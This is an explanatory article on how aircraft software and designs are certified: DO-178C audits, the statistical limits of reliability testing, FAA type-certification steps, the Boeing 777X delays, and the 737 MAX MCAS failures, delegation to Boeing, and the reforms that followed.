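An authority or its designee typically checks the developer's work through four audits, known as stages of involvement. The number and thoroughness of the audits depend on the software level and the developer's record.

The planning audit comes before most of the coding. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* treats it as the milestone that closes planning. The auditor reads the developer's plans and standards to check whether following them would meet every applicable objective. If not, the authority withholds its agreement. The developer may carry on, but it risks building software under a process that the authority will not accept.

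At the development audit, which usually takes place when at least half of the design and code exists, the auditor samples requirements, such as the requirement that the trim monitor cut the power after half a second of uncommanded movement. The auditor follows each one through the design to the code, then picks other pieces of code and works back to their requirements. The auditor also looks at review records and how the developer handled changes. If the auditor finds a broken trace, the developer has to look for the same problem outside the sample. The developer can't claim credit for the affected objectives until it has corrected the problem.

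The verification audit follows once much of the testing is complete. The auditor samples test cases and results, compares them with the requirements, and asks how the developer dealt with code that the tests did not reach. For objectives that require independence, the auditor checks who did the reviews. If the audit goes badly, the developer cannot count the affected tests as evidence, and this can delay official flight tests that depend on the software.

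By the final audit, the developer has built the version it wants to install. The auditor checks that the records describe that exact version, that the developer has closed earlier findings, and that any known faults left in the software are acceptable. Failing this audit delays approval of the software, and therefore of the aircraft that needs it.

Sampling works better for judging the developer's process than for finding isolated mistakes. If 5% of the traces are broken, an auditor who examines 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are broken, the chance falls to 18%. Auditors improve these odds by choosing the most critical or complicated requirements, but they still depend on the developer's reviewers to find most errors.

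### How much testing can prove

This checking of plans and records matters more for the most critical software, because engineers can't run it for long enough to measure how often it fails.

Suppose software fails at a constant average rate of *p* per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, engineers need a test so long that software with a rate of *p* would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through it:

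e^(−*pn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

For one failure in a billion hours, *n* is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would still take 34 years. These figures assume that no failure occurs. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the engineers correct the fault, they must test the new version of the software.

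Testing is more useful for less severe failures. Showing that software meets the limit for major failures, one in 100,000 hours, takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 computers could complete in about four months. The limit for hazardous failures, one in 10 million hours, would take the same computers 34 years. A flight-test programme of 3,000 hours without a failure supports a rate of about one in 1,000 hours, which is a million times higher than the limit for catastrophic failures. The test inputs must also resemble what the software will meet in service, and the rarest situations are hard to reproduce because nobody knows in advance what they are.

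Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether other statistical methods could avoid this limit. One method extrapolates from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but observing the very rare failures that matter still takes an impractically long time. Another combines several versions of a program, written by different teams, and multiplies their failure rates. Butler and Finelli objected that this assumes the versions fail independently, and that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. Earlier, Knight and Leveson (1986) had compared 27 versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

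Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They asked what someone should believe after *t* hours without a failure. If that person began with no particular view about the failure rate, the probability of another *s* hours without a failure is

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure gives only even odds of another thousand. Anyone who believes the software will run for a billion hours must have had strong grounds for that belief before the test began.

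### Process evidence and the service record

For critical software, an authority can supply those grounds only by looking at how the developer made it. The argument for such evidence is that particular checks catch particular kinds of mistake. A second reader may notice that the author misunderstood a requirement, while tracing code back to the requirements exposes code that none of them calls for. A thorough developer may produce software with no dangerous faults, which will not fail dangerously however long it runs.

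Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, expressed this mathematically. Let *q* be the probability that the software has no relevant faults, and let *p* be its failure probability per use if it does have them. The chance of surviving *n* uses is at least

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The probability that a system will never fail dangerously because of a fault is at least *q*, the probability that it has no dangerous faults. If process evidence justifies 90% confidence that the trim monitor is free of dangerous faults, it justifies at least 90% confidence that the monitor will never fail dangerously because of one. No feasible test could support that directly. But *q* is hard to justify, and it has to be much higher than 90% for an aeroplane with many such systems. With 100 of them, each would need a *q* of 99.9% to give about a 90% chance that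 none has a dangerous fault.

Critics object that the rigour of development does not measure how often software fails. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, along with 12 more requirements for independence and a stricter coverage criterion. Yet the permitted probability of a catastrophic failure is a hundred times lower than that of a hazardous one. Nobody has shown that the extra work makes software fail a hundred times less often, and DO-178C itself states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Tables that list software levels beside failure rates, as Rapita Systems does, can easily mislead readers. The standard also leaves much of its reasoning unstated. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway began reconstructing the argument that connects its objectives to safety.

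Defenders of this approach can point to decades of airline service. The FAA has kept its numerical targets since the 1970s because, it says, the safety achieved in service under its guidance is still acceptable. This is good evidence that the whole approach works, including fail-safe design and engineers' judgement, but weaker evidence for any particular software level. Even 450 million hours without a given failure would support only a rate of about one failure per 150 million hours, and those hours accumulate long after the authority has had to decide whether to certify the design.

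A design can also have a good record and still contain a fault. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011) found that one unit had supplied false data and that a design limitation in the flight-control software had let the data affect the controls. The Bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. Under the 3/*p* rule, that many hours without a failure would support a rate of about one in 9 million. That rate is far lower than any test programme could show, but still about a hundred times higher than one in a billion.

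The record also does not show which of the 71 objectives matter most, so regulators have little basis for dropping any of them, even if some add cost without making aircraft safer.

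## Testing, findings and the type certificate

Once the FAA has accepted the certification plan, the applicant carries it out by generating data through testing, analysis or inspection. It then argues in written reports that the data show each requirement is met. This step is the showing of compliance. The FAA or a designee reads the argument and, if it is sound, finds compliance. When a manufacturer takes a part from a certified helicopter and fits it to a new one, the old test data are still valid, but the manufacturer has to show again that they prove compliance for the new helicopter.

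According to the FAA's order, a report should convince the agency of the "overwhelming likelihood" that the design meets the requirement. The agency approves data, not methods of analysis, so it keeps no list of approved computer programs. Even an engineer who uses a well-known program has to show that its results are valid for the specific problem.

The table follows the usual order of the main steps, though they often overlap.

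| Step | Entry condition | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity inspection | Applicant's signed statement that the test article matches the design data | Measurements, and records of materials and processes | No official test until the applicant resolves the mismatch |
| Engineering test | Approved test plan and a passed conformity inspection | Results, and a record signed by the witness | A design change, a new test or both |
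| Company flight tests | Experimental airworthiness certificate | The applicant's flight-test report | More work by the applicant, and no TIA |
| Type Inspection Authorization (TIA) | FAA acceptance of the applicant's results | Technical data and a review of flight risks | Official flight tests cannot start |
| Official flight tests | A TIA and an inspection of the aircraft | Measurements and pilots' judgements | Written notice of the fault, or a halt to testing |
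| Operational evaluation | For evaluation flights, a TIA that includes them | Flights, manuals and training courses | Further changes or restrictions before airlines can use the aircraft |
| Final board and certificate | Completed findings and a statement of compliance | A review of every open item | No certificate until the applicant resolves them |
| Type inspection report | The certificate | Results of all inspections and tests under the TIA | Too late to hold back the certificate |

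### Conformity inspection and engineering tests

Suppose a bracket passes its strength test but turns out to be 4 mm thick, when the drawing calls for 3 mm. The brackets in service will be thinner than the one tested, so nobody knows whether they would pass.

A conformity inspection is meant to catch differences between the test article and its design before the test. The applicant inspects the whole article and signs a statement that it matches the design data. FAA engineers choose the features that could affect the result, and FAA manufacturing inspectors check those, often by watching the applicant's inspectors measure them. If they find discrepancies, they can ask the applicant to inspect everything again. The applicant may correct a mismatch, change the drawing or argue that the mismatch does not matter. An FAA project manager or designee has to rule on the mismatch in each case.

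Even a bracket within its tolerance can give misleading test results. If the drawing allows 2.9 to 3.1 mm and the test bracket measures 3.1, it will be a little stronger than most of the brackets produced later. An FAA engineer concerned about this can ask the inspector to check for it.

In a compliance inspection, an engineer checks the design against the rules, for instance to see whether pipes carrying flammable fluid run too close to a source of ignition. This differs from a conformity inspection, which a part can pass by matching its drawing even if the drawing itself breaks a rule.

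For an engineering test, such as a landing gear drop test or a burn test of cabin material, the applicant writes a step-by-step procedure with pass and fail criteria, and the FAA approves it. An authorised witness watches the test, or only the critical parts of a long test, and signs a record confirming that the applicant followed the procedure. After an engine's endurance test, the manufacturer should leave the engine assembled and dirty until the inspector arrives, because cleaning could remove metal particles or traces of a leak.

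### The experimental certificate and company test flights

A standard airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches an approved design. A prototype has no approved design, so it needs an experimental certificate for its first flight. The applicant tells the FAA the purpose of the flights, where they will take place and roughly how many there will be. The FAA can inspect the aircraft and set limits that protect the public, or refuse the certificate, in which case the aircraft cannot fly. The FAA does not require proof that the prototype meets the standards for an airliner, because the applicant needs to fly it to find out whether it does.

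Many company flights are for research, and their results are not used in certification. When the applicant flies to show compliance, it needs an experimental certificate for that purpose. It also has to record the aircraft's configuration on every flight so that the FAA can tell whether the data apply to the final design.

The regulations require the company to flight-test the aircraft before the TIA. Under 14 CFR 21.35, the applicant must first show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, has passed the necessary ground inspections and tests, and conforms to the type design, and must submit a report on its own flight tests. The burden of proof therefore stays with the applicant, and FAA pilots are not the first to find out how a new aircraft behaves. The FAA can agree to test at the same time as the company to avoid flying everything twice, but it must issue a TIA for the concurrent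 flights.

A company can therefore, at its own commercial risk, build test articles, run research tests with no official present, fly prototypes for years and order parts for aircraft it hopes to sell. But it cannot lawfully fly a prototype without an airworthiness certificate, and an experimental certificate does not allow it to carry people or cargo for pay.

### Official flight tests

FAA specialists read the company's flight-test report and choose which tests their own pilots will repeat. People from outside the project help review the risks of the planned flights, and someone with the authority must accept any remaining risk. On a large project, the Type Certification Board can meet the applicant to settle open questions before the flights begin.

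The FAA issues the TIA when it has finished examining the technical data, or has seen enough to expect that the aircraft will comply. It can also issue the TIA in parts, to establish basic airworthiness and the safety of the test flights before moving on to the next set of tests.

Inspectors examine the prototype while the applicant builds it, then inspect the whole aircraft just before the official flights. After that inspection, nobody may work on it without the inspector's agreement. FAA pilots then check the performance figures and judge how the aircraft handles, which requires more than measurements.

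Later the aircraft undergoes flight tests meant to show that its equipment works reliably. 14 CFR 21.35 requires at least 300 hours of these tests if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The tests can expose frequent faults but are unlikely to reveal rare ones.

### From operational evaluation to the certificate

A separate group of FAA specialists assesses how airlines will use the aircraft. They decide what training its pilots need and which equipment may be out of order at departure, and they review its maintenance programme. These evaluators can disagree with the engineers. The FAA warns in its order that an aircraft could receive a type certificate and still be unacceptable for operation, so the evaluators take part in the flight tests and may fly the aircraft themselves.

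The FAA can issue the type certificate before all of the maintenance instructions are ready. It must have approved the airworthiness limitations, which are mandatory, but the manufacturer can finish the rest by the first delivery or the first standard airworthiness certificate, whichever comes later.

The applicant also signs a statement that it has complied with the applicable requirements. The FAA may choose not to review some of the data, so this statement can rest partly on evidence that no official has read. If the statement is false, the FAA can refuse or revoke the certificate.

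At the final board meeting, FAA managers review the flight manual, the open items and any finding still in doubt. The FAA signs the certificate once the local office and the policy division agree that nothing remains unresolved. The type inspection report is due within 90 days after that. It lists every change to the prototype during the tests and states whether the applicant made each one voluntarily or the FAA required it because a test had shown non-compliance.

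### The Boeing 777X

The 777X is a family of large twin-engine airliners with new GE9X engines from GE Aerospace. Boeing wants to add the first model, the 777-9, to the original 777's type certificate. Its wingtips fold so that it fits existing airport gates. In 2018 the FAA wrote special conditions for the folding wingtips.

According to Up in the Sky's *Kan Boeing eindelijk verder met 777X?* (2025), Boeing first planned to deliver the aircraft in 2020.

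| Date | Event | First delivery then expected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Boeing launches the 777X | 2020 |
| January 2020 | First flight | 2021 |
| May 2021 | The FAA declines to issue a TIA | Late 2023 |
| July 2024 | The FAA issues the first part of the TIA | 2025 |
| October 2024 | Test flights are at a halt after an engine-mount failure | 2026 |
| November 2025 | The FAA clears the third part | 2027 |
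| November 2026 | Testing continues | 2027, but not in the first quarter |

In December 2020, a Boeing test aircraft pitched without a command from its pilots. In May 2021, the FAA told Boeing by letter that the aircraft was not ready for a TIA. In wording close to that of its own order, the agency said the data did not yet make the design appear mature and likely to comply. Boeing had not shown that it had carried out all the corrective actions for the pitching, and its software was behind schedule. The FAA did not think it could realistically certify the aircraft before mid-to-late 2023. Boeing could still fly the prototypes on experimental certificates, as it had for the previous 16 months.

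Official flight tests began in July 2024. In August, Boeing found that a thrust link had failed on one test aircraft. Thrust links are part of the engine mount and carry the engine's push to the airframe. Boeing found cracks in the links of other test aircraft and did not resume test flights until January 2025.

The FAA has authorised the tests in stages. In November 2025 it cleared the third of five, the largest, according to Reuters' *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials* (2025), which cited the trade publication The Air Current. Boeing confirmed the clearance in FlightGlobal's *Boeing confirms next step of 777-9 certification testing*. In 2026 the FAA approved "Phase 4B", which suggests it had divided the fourth stage too. Military Aerospace's *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service* reported that Boeing still expected certification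 that year.

Work on pilot training has proceeded at the same time. According to Boeing (2026), the FAA and EASA gave initial approval to the 777-9's simulators in February. Regulators will use the simulators to check the training courses before airline pilots take them.

That month GE disclosed a possible durability problem with the GE9X's mid-seal, which connects the front and rear sections of the engine. In September, Singh and Tiwary's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reported that GE had redesigned the seal and begun shipping engines fitted with it. GE shipped them at its own risk because the FAA had not yet approved the new part.

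The seal affects the 777-9's certification in two ways, which news reports often treat as one. A twin-engine airliner needs a special approval, known as ETOPS, to fly routes more than an hour from a diversion airport. Boeing said that the FAA would not let it begin the ETOPS flight tests until there was a complete certification plan for the seal, according to CAPA's *GE Aerospace expecting FAA certification for engines with upgraded mid-seal*. On 22 October, the FAA said that the engines used in those tests did not need the new seal, but that it would not certify the 777-9 before approving the design, according to iXBT Live's *В США сертификация лайнеров Boeing 777-9 будет зависеть от одобрения авиадвигателей GE9X*. Presumably the old seal lasts long enough for a limited number of test flights, but not for airline service.

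GE hopes for approval by the end of 2026, and its finance chief said in September that the seal would not delay entry into service. A day earlier at the same conference, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had blamed the seal for tests that might run into 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Shares Fall as Company Sees 777X Tests Spilling Into 2027* (2026), but he still expected deliveries that year.

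In early November, a 777-9 arrived in Bolivia to fly from an airport 3,104 metres above sea level, where thin air reduces thrust and lift. Another was testing in crosswinds in Iceland, and Boeing had brought a third back into use to speed up the programme (details from VietnamPlus' *Boeing thử nghiệm máy bay hai động cơ lớn nhất thế giới*). Boeing had told Lufthansa, its first customer, not to expect an aircraft in the first quarter of 2027. Lufthansa now hopes to receive one in the second quarter but has no guarantee, according to iXBT's *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026). Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*, a podcast from the same month, predicted another delay to certification.

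### Delay from defects and delay from review

The programme is seven years late and has cost Boeing more than $15 billion in accounting charges. Gracias (2026), in *The Largest Commercial Jet Engine On Earth*, blames problems that include cracks in the thrust links and the mid-seal. But Boeing had moved the first delivery from 2020 to 2025 before the thrust link failed, so these two defects can explain at most the last two years of the delay.

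Boeing attributes much of the delay to review, saying that the FAA has asked for considerably more documentation and oversight since the 737 MAX crashes, as Up in the Sky reported. In September 2025, Ortberg said that the company had found no new technical problems but still had a great deal of certification work to do. According to the FAA's 2021 letter, however, the agency was waiting for data and software that Boeing had not delivered. Both accounts may be partly right, since a project slows down when the authority asks for more evidence and slows further if the manufacturer supplies it late. The pandemic also reduced demand for large airliners, and a strike stopped work at Boeing's factories in the autumn of 2024.

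One way to separate the causes of delay is to ask whether the aircraft would have been ready if the FAA had approved every document the day it arrived. It would not have been ready with cracked thrust links, so that defect caused the five months without flights. The seal delay has both causes, because GE needed time to redesign the seal and the FAA needs time to review the new one.

The time taken by document review alone is easier to see with Boeing's 737 MAX 10. In mid-September 2026, Boeing said that it had finished all the flight tests and that regulators were evaluating the documents. The FAA approved the aircraft on 20 October, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The review therefore took at least five weeks after the last test flight. For the 777X, no public record shows how long each document spent at Boeing and at the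 FAA, so outsiders cannot say how much of the seven years was due to either.

### What a type certificate asserts

If the FAA certifies the 777-9, it will assert that the design meets the requirements in its certification basis and has no feature that makes it unsafe for its category. The certificate covers the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft, and the aircraft's operating limitations. The approval applies only within those limitations.

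Production approval and each aircraft's own airworthiness certificate, not the type certificate, cover whether Boeing has built a particular aircraft correctly. The FAA can issue a type certificate without its staff having checked every calculation, and a certified part can still wear out sooner than its maker expected. The FAA certified the GE9X in September 2020, after GE had run it for about 5,000 hours and 8,000 cycles, according to iXBT Live. GE disclosed the problem with the seal more than five years later, before the engine had carried any paying passengers.

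## Who makes the decision, and what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Employees of the manufacturer make many of the findings behind an American type certificate on the FAA's behalf. Federal law lets the agency delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private persons, and most of the world's aviation authorities delegate in some form. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes within five months killed 346 people, investigators asked how much an authority can safely delegate.

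Authorities delegate mainly because they can't employ enough engineers to do all the work themselves. The travel blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (View from the Wing, 2026) gives rough figures of 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design better.

### Designees and company units

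An individual designee is often an engineer with one speciality, such as structures. The FAA checks the engineer's qualifications, limits what he or she may approve, and supervises the work. When a designee signs a form accepting a stress analysis, the signature counts as the FAA's finding. Some designees are independent consultants, and others work for the applicant.

In 2005 the FAA introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company instead of appointing each person. The company sets up a unit whose members make findings for the FAA, following an FAA-approved manual. At the start of most projects the unit notifies the FAA, which decides which findings to make itself. FAA staff then audit the unit and sample its work.

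A unit member legally represents the FAA. But the company pays the member's salary, and rejecting a colleague's report may delay an aircraft the company has already sold.

The FAA always issues the type certificate itself, and it keeps responsibility for special conditions and any other matters it reserves during planning. It can change how much of the remaining work it delegates during a project, and often delegates more as it gains confidence in the applicant. Under EASA's system, by contrast, a European manufacturer with an approved design organisation declares compliance in its own name, and its engineers do not act for EASA when they check the work.

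In 2017 the FAA and the industry associations proposed to go further. According to the third edition of their guide, the FAA was then involved, directly or through designees, in nearly all of an applicant's compliance activities, although the law did not require this. The FAA and the associations wanted companies to progress towards "applicant showing only", in which the FAA would accept a company's compliance data without review by an official or a designee once the company had proved its competence. The agency would audit the company's processes and concentrate on the riskiest work.

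The guide gives several reasons. The applicant is legally responsible for compliance and should be able to achieve it without relying on the FAA. Reviewers differ in what they know and conclude, so standard procedures should give more consistent results. Faster certification also puts safety improvements into service sooner. These reasons are sound for familiar work, but a company's record is weaker evidence when a feature is novel. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in the same year the guide was published.

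### MCAS as Boeing first described it

In June 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a change to the existing 737, so parts of the design could meet older requirements. The new engines were larger and sat further forward. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, their housings produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter at a point where the regulations require it to feel heavier. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser at the tail.

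The first version worked only in tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees.

Boeing's engineers rated the hazard of MCAS activating wrongly in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. They assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement in about one second and react within another three. In their simulator tests, they moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor fault that might trigger it, as the US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), so the test pilots did not face the vibrating control column and the false speed and altitude warnings that the same fault would set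 off. The FAA had a hazard rating and simulator results to support it, but nobody had tested the emergency that airline pilots would face.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. According to the report, several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency.

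The House committee also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system, which gave FAA engineers little reason to ask for more information.

The main technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The team believed that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have opened an issue paper on it, because Boeing was using the stabiliser to change how the controls felt rather than to trim the aircraft. An issue paper would have left the question for the FAA to decide, and the team thought it would probably have exposed the danger that the stabiliser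 could overpower the pilots' other controls.

### One sensor

The 737 has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, and the ban on single failures covers catastrophic conditions but not major ones.

In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. FAA engineers could see from the documents that the system used one sensor, but to object they would have had to challenge the rating, and they did not have the 2012 test result.

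### The larger system of 2016

Test flights in early 2016 showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force trigger and raised the maximum stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit.

Raising the limit on each MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the pilots' reaction time far more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so it reached the original limit in just over two seconds. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would have been too late to interrupt the movement, but the movement was small. Reaching the new limit took more than nine seconds. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would stop the stabiliser at about 1.1 degrees, while one who needed ten seconds would be too late to prevent the full 2.5. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the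 pilots stopped trimming, so two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser by five degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that Boeing had not consistently updated its certification documents, including the hazard and safety assessments, to reflect the change, or identified how much extra work it might cause for the crew. The FAA later said that no new assessment was needed because the change did not affect high-speed flight, where a given stabiliser movement has the greatest effect. That argument accounts for the effect of a single movement, but not of repeated movements during a confusing emergency soon after take-off.

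The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

### Manuals and training

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training evaluators to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The evaluators agreed, but they knew only about the earlier version of MCAS. Their decision was sensible given what they had been told, since pilots gain little from reading about software they will probably never encounter.

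By November the technical pilot had seen MCAS act at low speed in a simulator. In January 2017 he again asked the evaluators to leave it out, saying that it worked far outside normal flight. They approved a training course that 737 pilots could complete on a computer. Boeing had a financial interest in this because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

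### Delegated findings and the certificate

The FAA at first delegated the approval of 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, according to the Inspector General's 2020 report. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's planned work was adequate. The team did not consider the high share of delegated plans unsafe in itself.

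The FAA certified the first MAX on 8 March 2017. Its managers had documents showing compliance with the requirements, and a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary later concluded that the certification process "was followed" (Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*). But the managers lacked an assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had spread the information across many documents, and different groups within the FAA had read different parts.

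### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor had been reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, who could not hold the aircraft up. The previous evening, another crew, with a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the trim motor and landed safely.

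Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. By then it had flight data implicating MCAS in the accident. In December its analysts estimated that, without a design change, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, again relying on pilots to handle an MCAS failure.

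Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots switched off the trim motor, but at that speed they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The American safety board agreed that MCAS had contributed, but said the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew handled the emergency.

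The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and cleared it to return in November 2020. The agency's reviewers had put MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first on their list of safety issues. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

### Competing explanations

The House committee put much of the blame on concealment. Strong evidence supports this, including the unreported simulator test and the 2013 decision about how to describe MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators. But a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed. Republicans on the committee called its report "partisan", according to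 Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

Fragmented review explains some communication failures that concealment does not. FAA flight-test staff knew about the larger MCAS and had no reason to hide it from colleagues, yet the engineers and training evaluators did not hear about it. The same may have happened inside Boeing, if the chief technical pilot did not know about the redesign when he first asked to remove MCAS from the manual.

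The assumption about pilots was probably the most damaging cause because it supported the hazard rating, which in turn made a single sensor acceptable and made the system look routine enough to delegate. FAA guidance allowed applicants to assume that a pilot would immediately trim away heavy control forces, so even an FAA engineer with no stake in the MAX might have reached the same rating. The ten-second test would have been a good reason to depart from that guidance, which is why the failure to report the test matters so much.

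In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. But no investigation has shown that pressure changed a particular finding about MCAS, and a delegate who believed the hazard rating would have approved the system without pressure.

The FAA was also short of expertise, though more staff would have helped only if someone had shown them the whole system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that the office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists and that some had limited knowledge of important technical features. The agency had very few experts on how people interact with automated systems. The Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in 2021, and the FAA agreed to carry out all 14 of his office's recommendations by 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

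### The 2020 Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The table covers the act's main remedies for the failures in the MAX project.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including systems that act without a pilot's command | FAA engineers did not know how MCAS had changed | In force; the FAA issued a notice on disclosure in March 2026 |
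| The FAA must validate assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on critical design features | Boeing's four-second assumption | In force, but dependent on FAA specialists |
| The FAA approves unit members and assigns them advisers, and companies may not interfere with their work | Pressure on delegates | In force; the FAA proposed a fine in 2025 |
| Manufacturers must run safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling hazards | Nobody assessed MCAS as a whole | Final rule in 2024, with compliance due in 2027 |
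| New airliner designs must have modern crew-alerting systems | Several confusing warnings at once | Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in 2022, on condition that Boeing made other improvements |

The Act also ordered an expert review of how aircraft manufacturers run their units. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency appointed 24 experts in January 2023 to review Boeing. Their February 2024 report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing had reorganised its unit to give managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but the panel found that the company could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. It also found that senior managers and other employees had different views of the company's safety culture.

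In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for several violations. Among them, it alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not comply. The member's refusal is some evidence that the protections work, but the alleged pressure suggests that the panel was right to worry, since the law had not prevented it.

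Congress had also considered a time limit on changes to old designs, after which a manufacturer would need a new certificate. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, studied the idea for the FAA and saw "no clear safety benefit" in it (Aviation Week, *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*). It favoured applying newer rules to the safety-critical parts of a changed aircraft. In 2024 Congress renewed several provisions of the Act and required unit members to take yearly training in ethics and reporting safety concerns.

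### More delegation or less

Supporters of more delegation can point to the long safety record of a system that already relied on it. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review team reported in 2019, accidents on American airlines had killed one passenger in more than ten years. Manufacturers also argue that officials waste time on routine checks. GAMA, the trade association for makers of smaller aircraft, wants the FAA to fully delegate projects for small aeroplanes and helicopters, and to let company units start more low-risk projects without first notifying the agency.

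The FAA has recently gathered evidence on one kind of delegation. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks. After eight months the inspectors had found comparable quality in both sets, and the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. This is better evidence than most regulators have, because the two groups did the same job over the same period. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and checking a finished aircraft against an approved design is easier than judging a new design.

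One argument for delegating less is that delegation can create conflicts of interest. Another is that officials who only audit procedures may lose the skill to recognise a dangerous design. According to AirInsight's *Whistleblower report critical of FAA oversight on Boeing*, a 2021 Senate committee report based on whistleblowers' accounts described the FAA as often short of staff and sometimes unable to certify complex systems. Doing all the work itself would take the FAA longer, and the agency would still need engineers who understood the designs.

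The MAX case supports a narrower rule than either side proposes. The FAA could have delegated most of the 91 plans without harm if it had kept responsibility for the MCAS hazard rating, tested the assumption behind it, and reopened the rating when Boeing expanded the system. To do this in future, the agency needs to identify a project's few critical assumptions early.

Political pressure now favours faster certification. In October 2026 the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, called for it, citing long approval times and foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). The FAA had approved the MAX 7 that August, after more than eight years. Congress had already asked in 2024 for an independent study of how type certification should work in future, which MITRE completed in November 2025. It was to cover digital tools, a risk-based model of certification,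 quicker corrective action and the practices of other countries' authorities. GAMA expected the study to be the starting point for redesigning the process.

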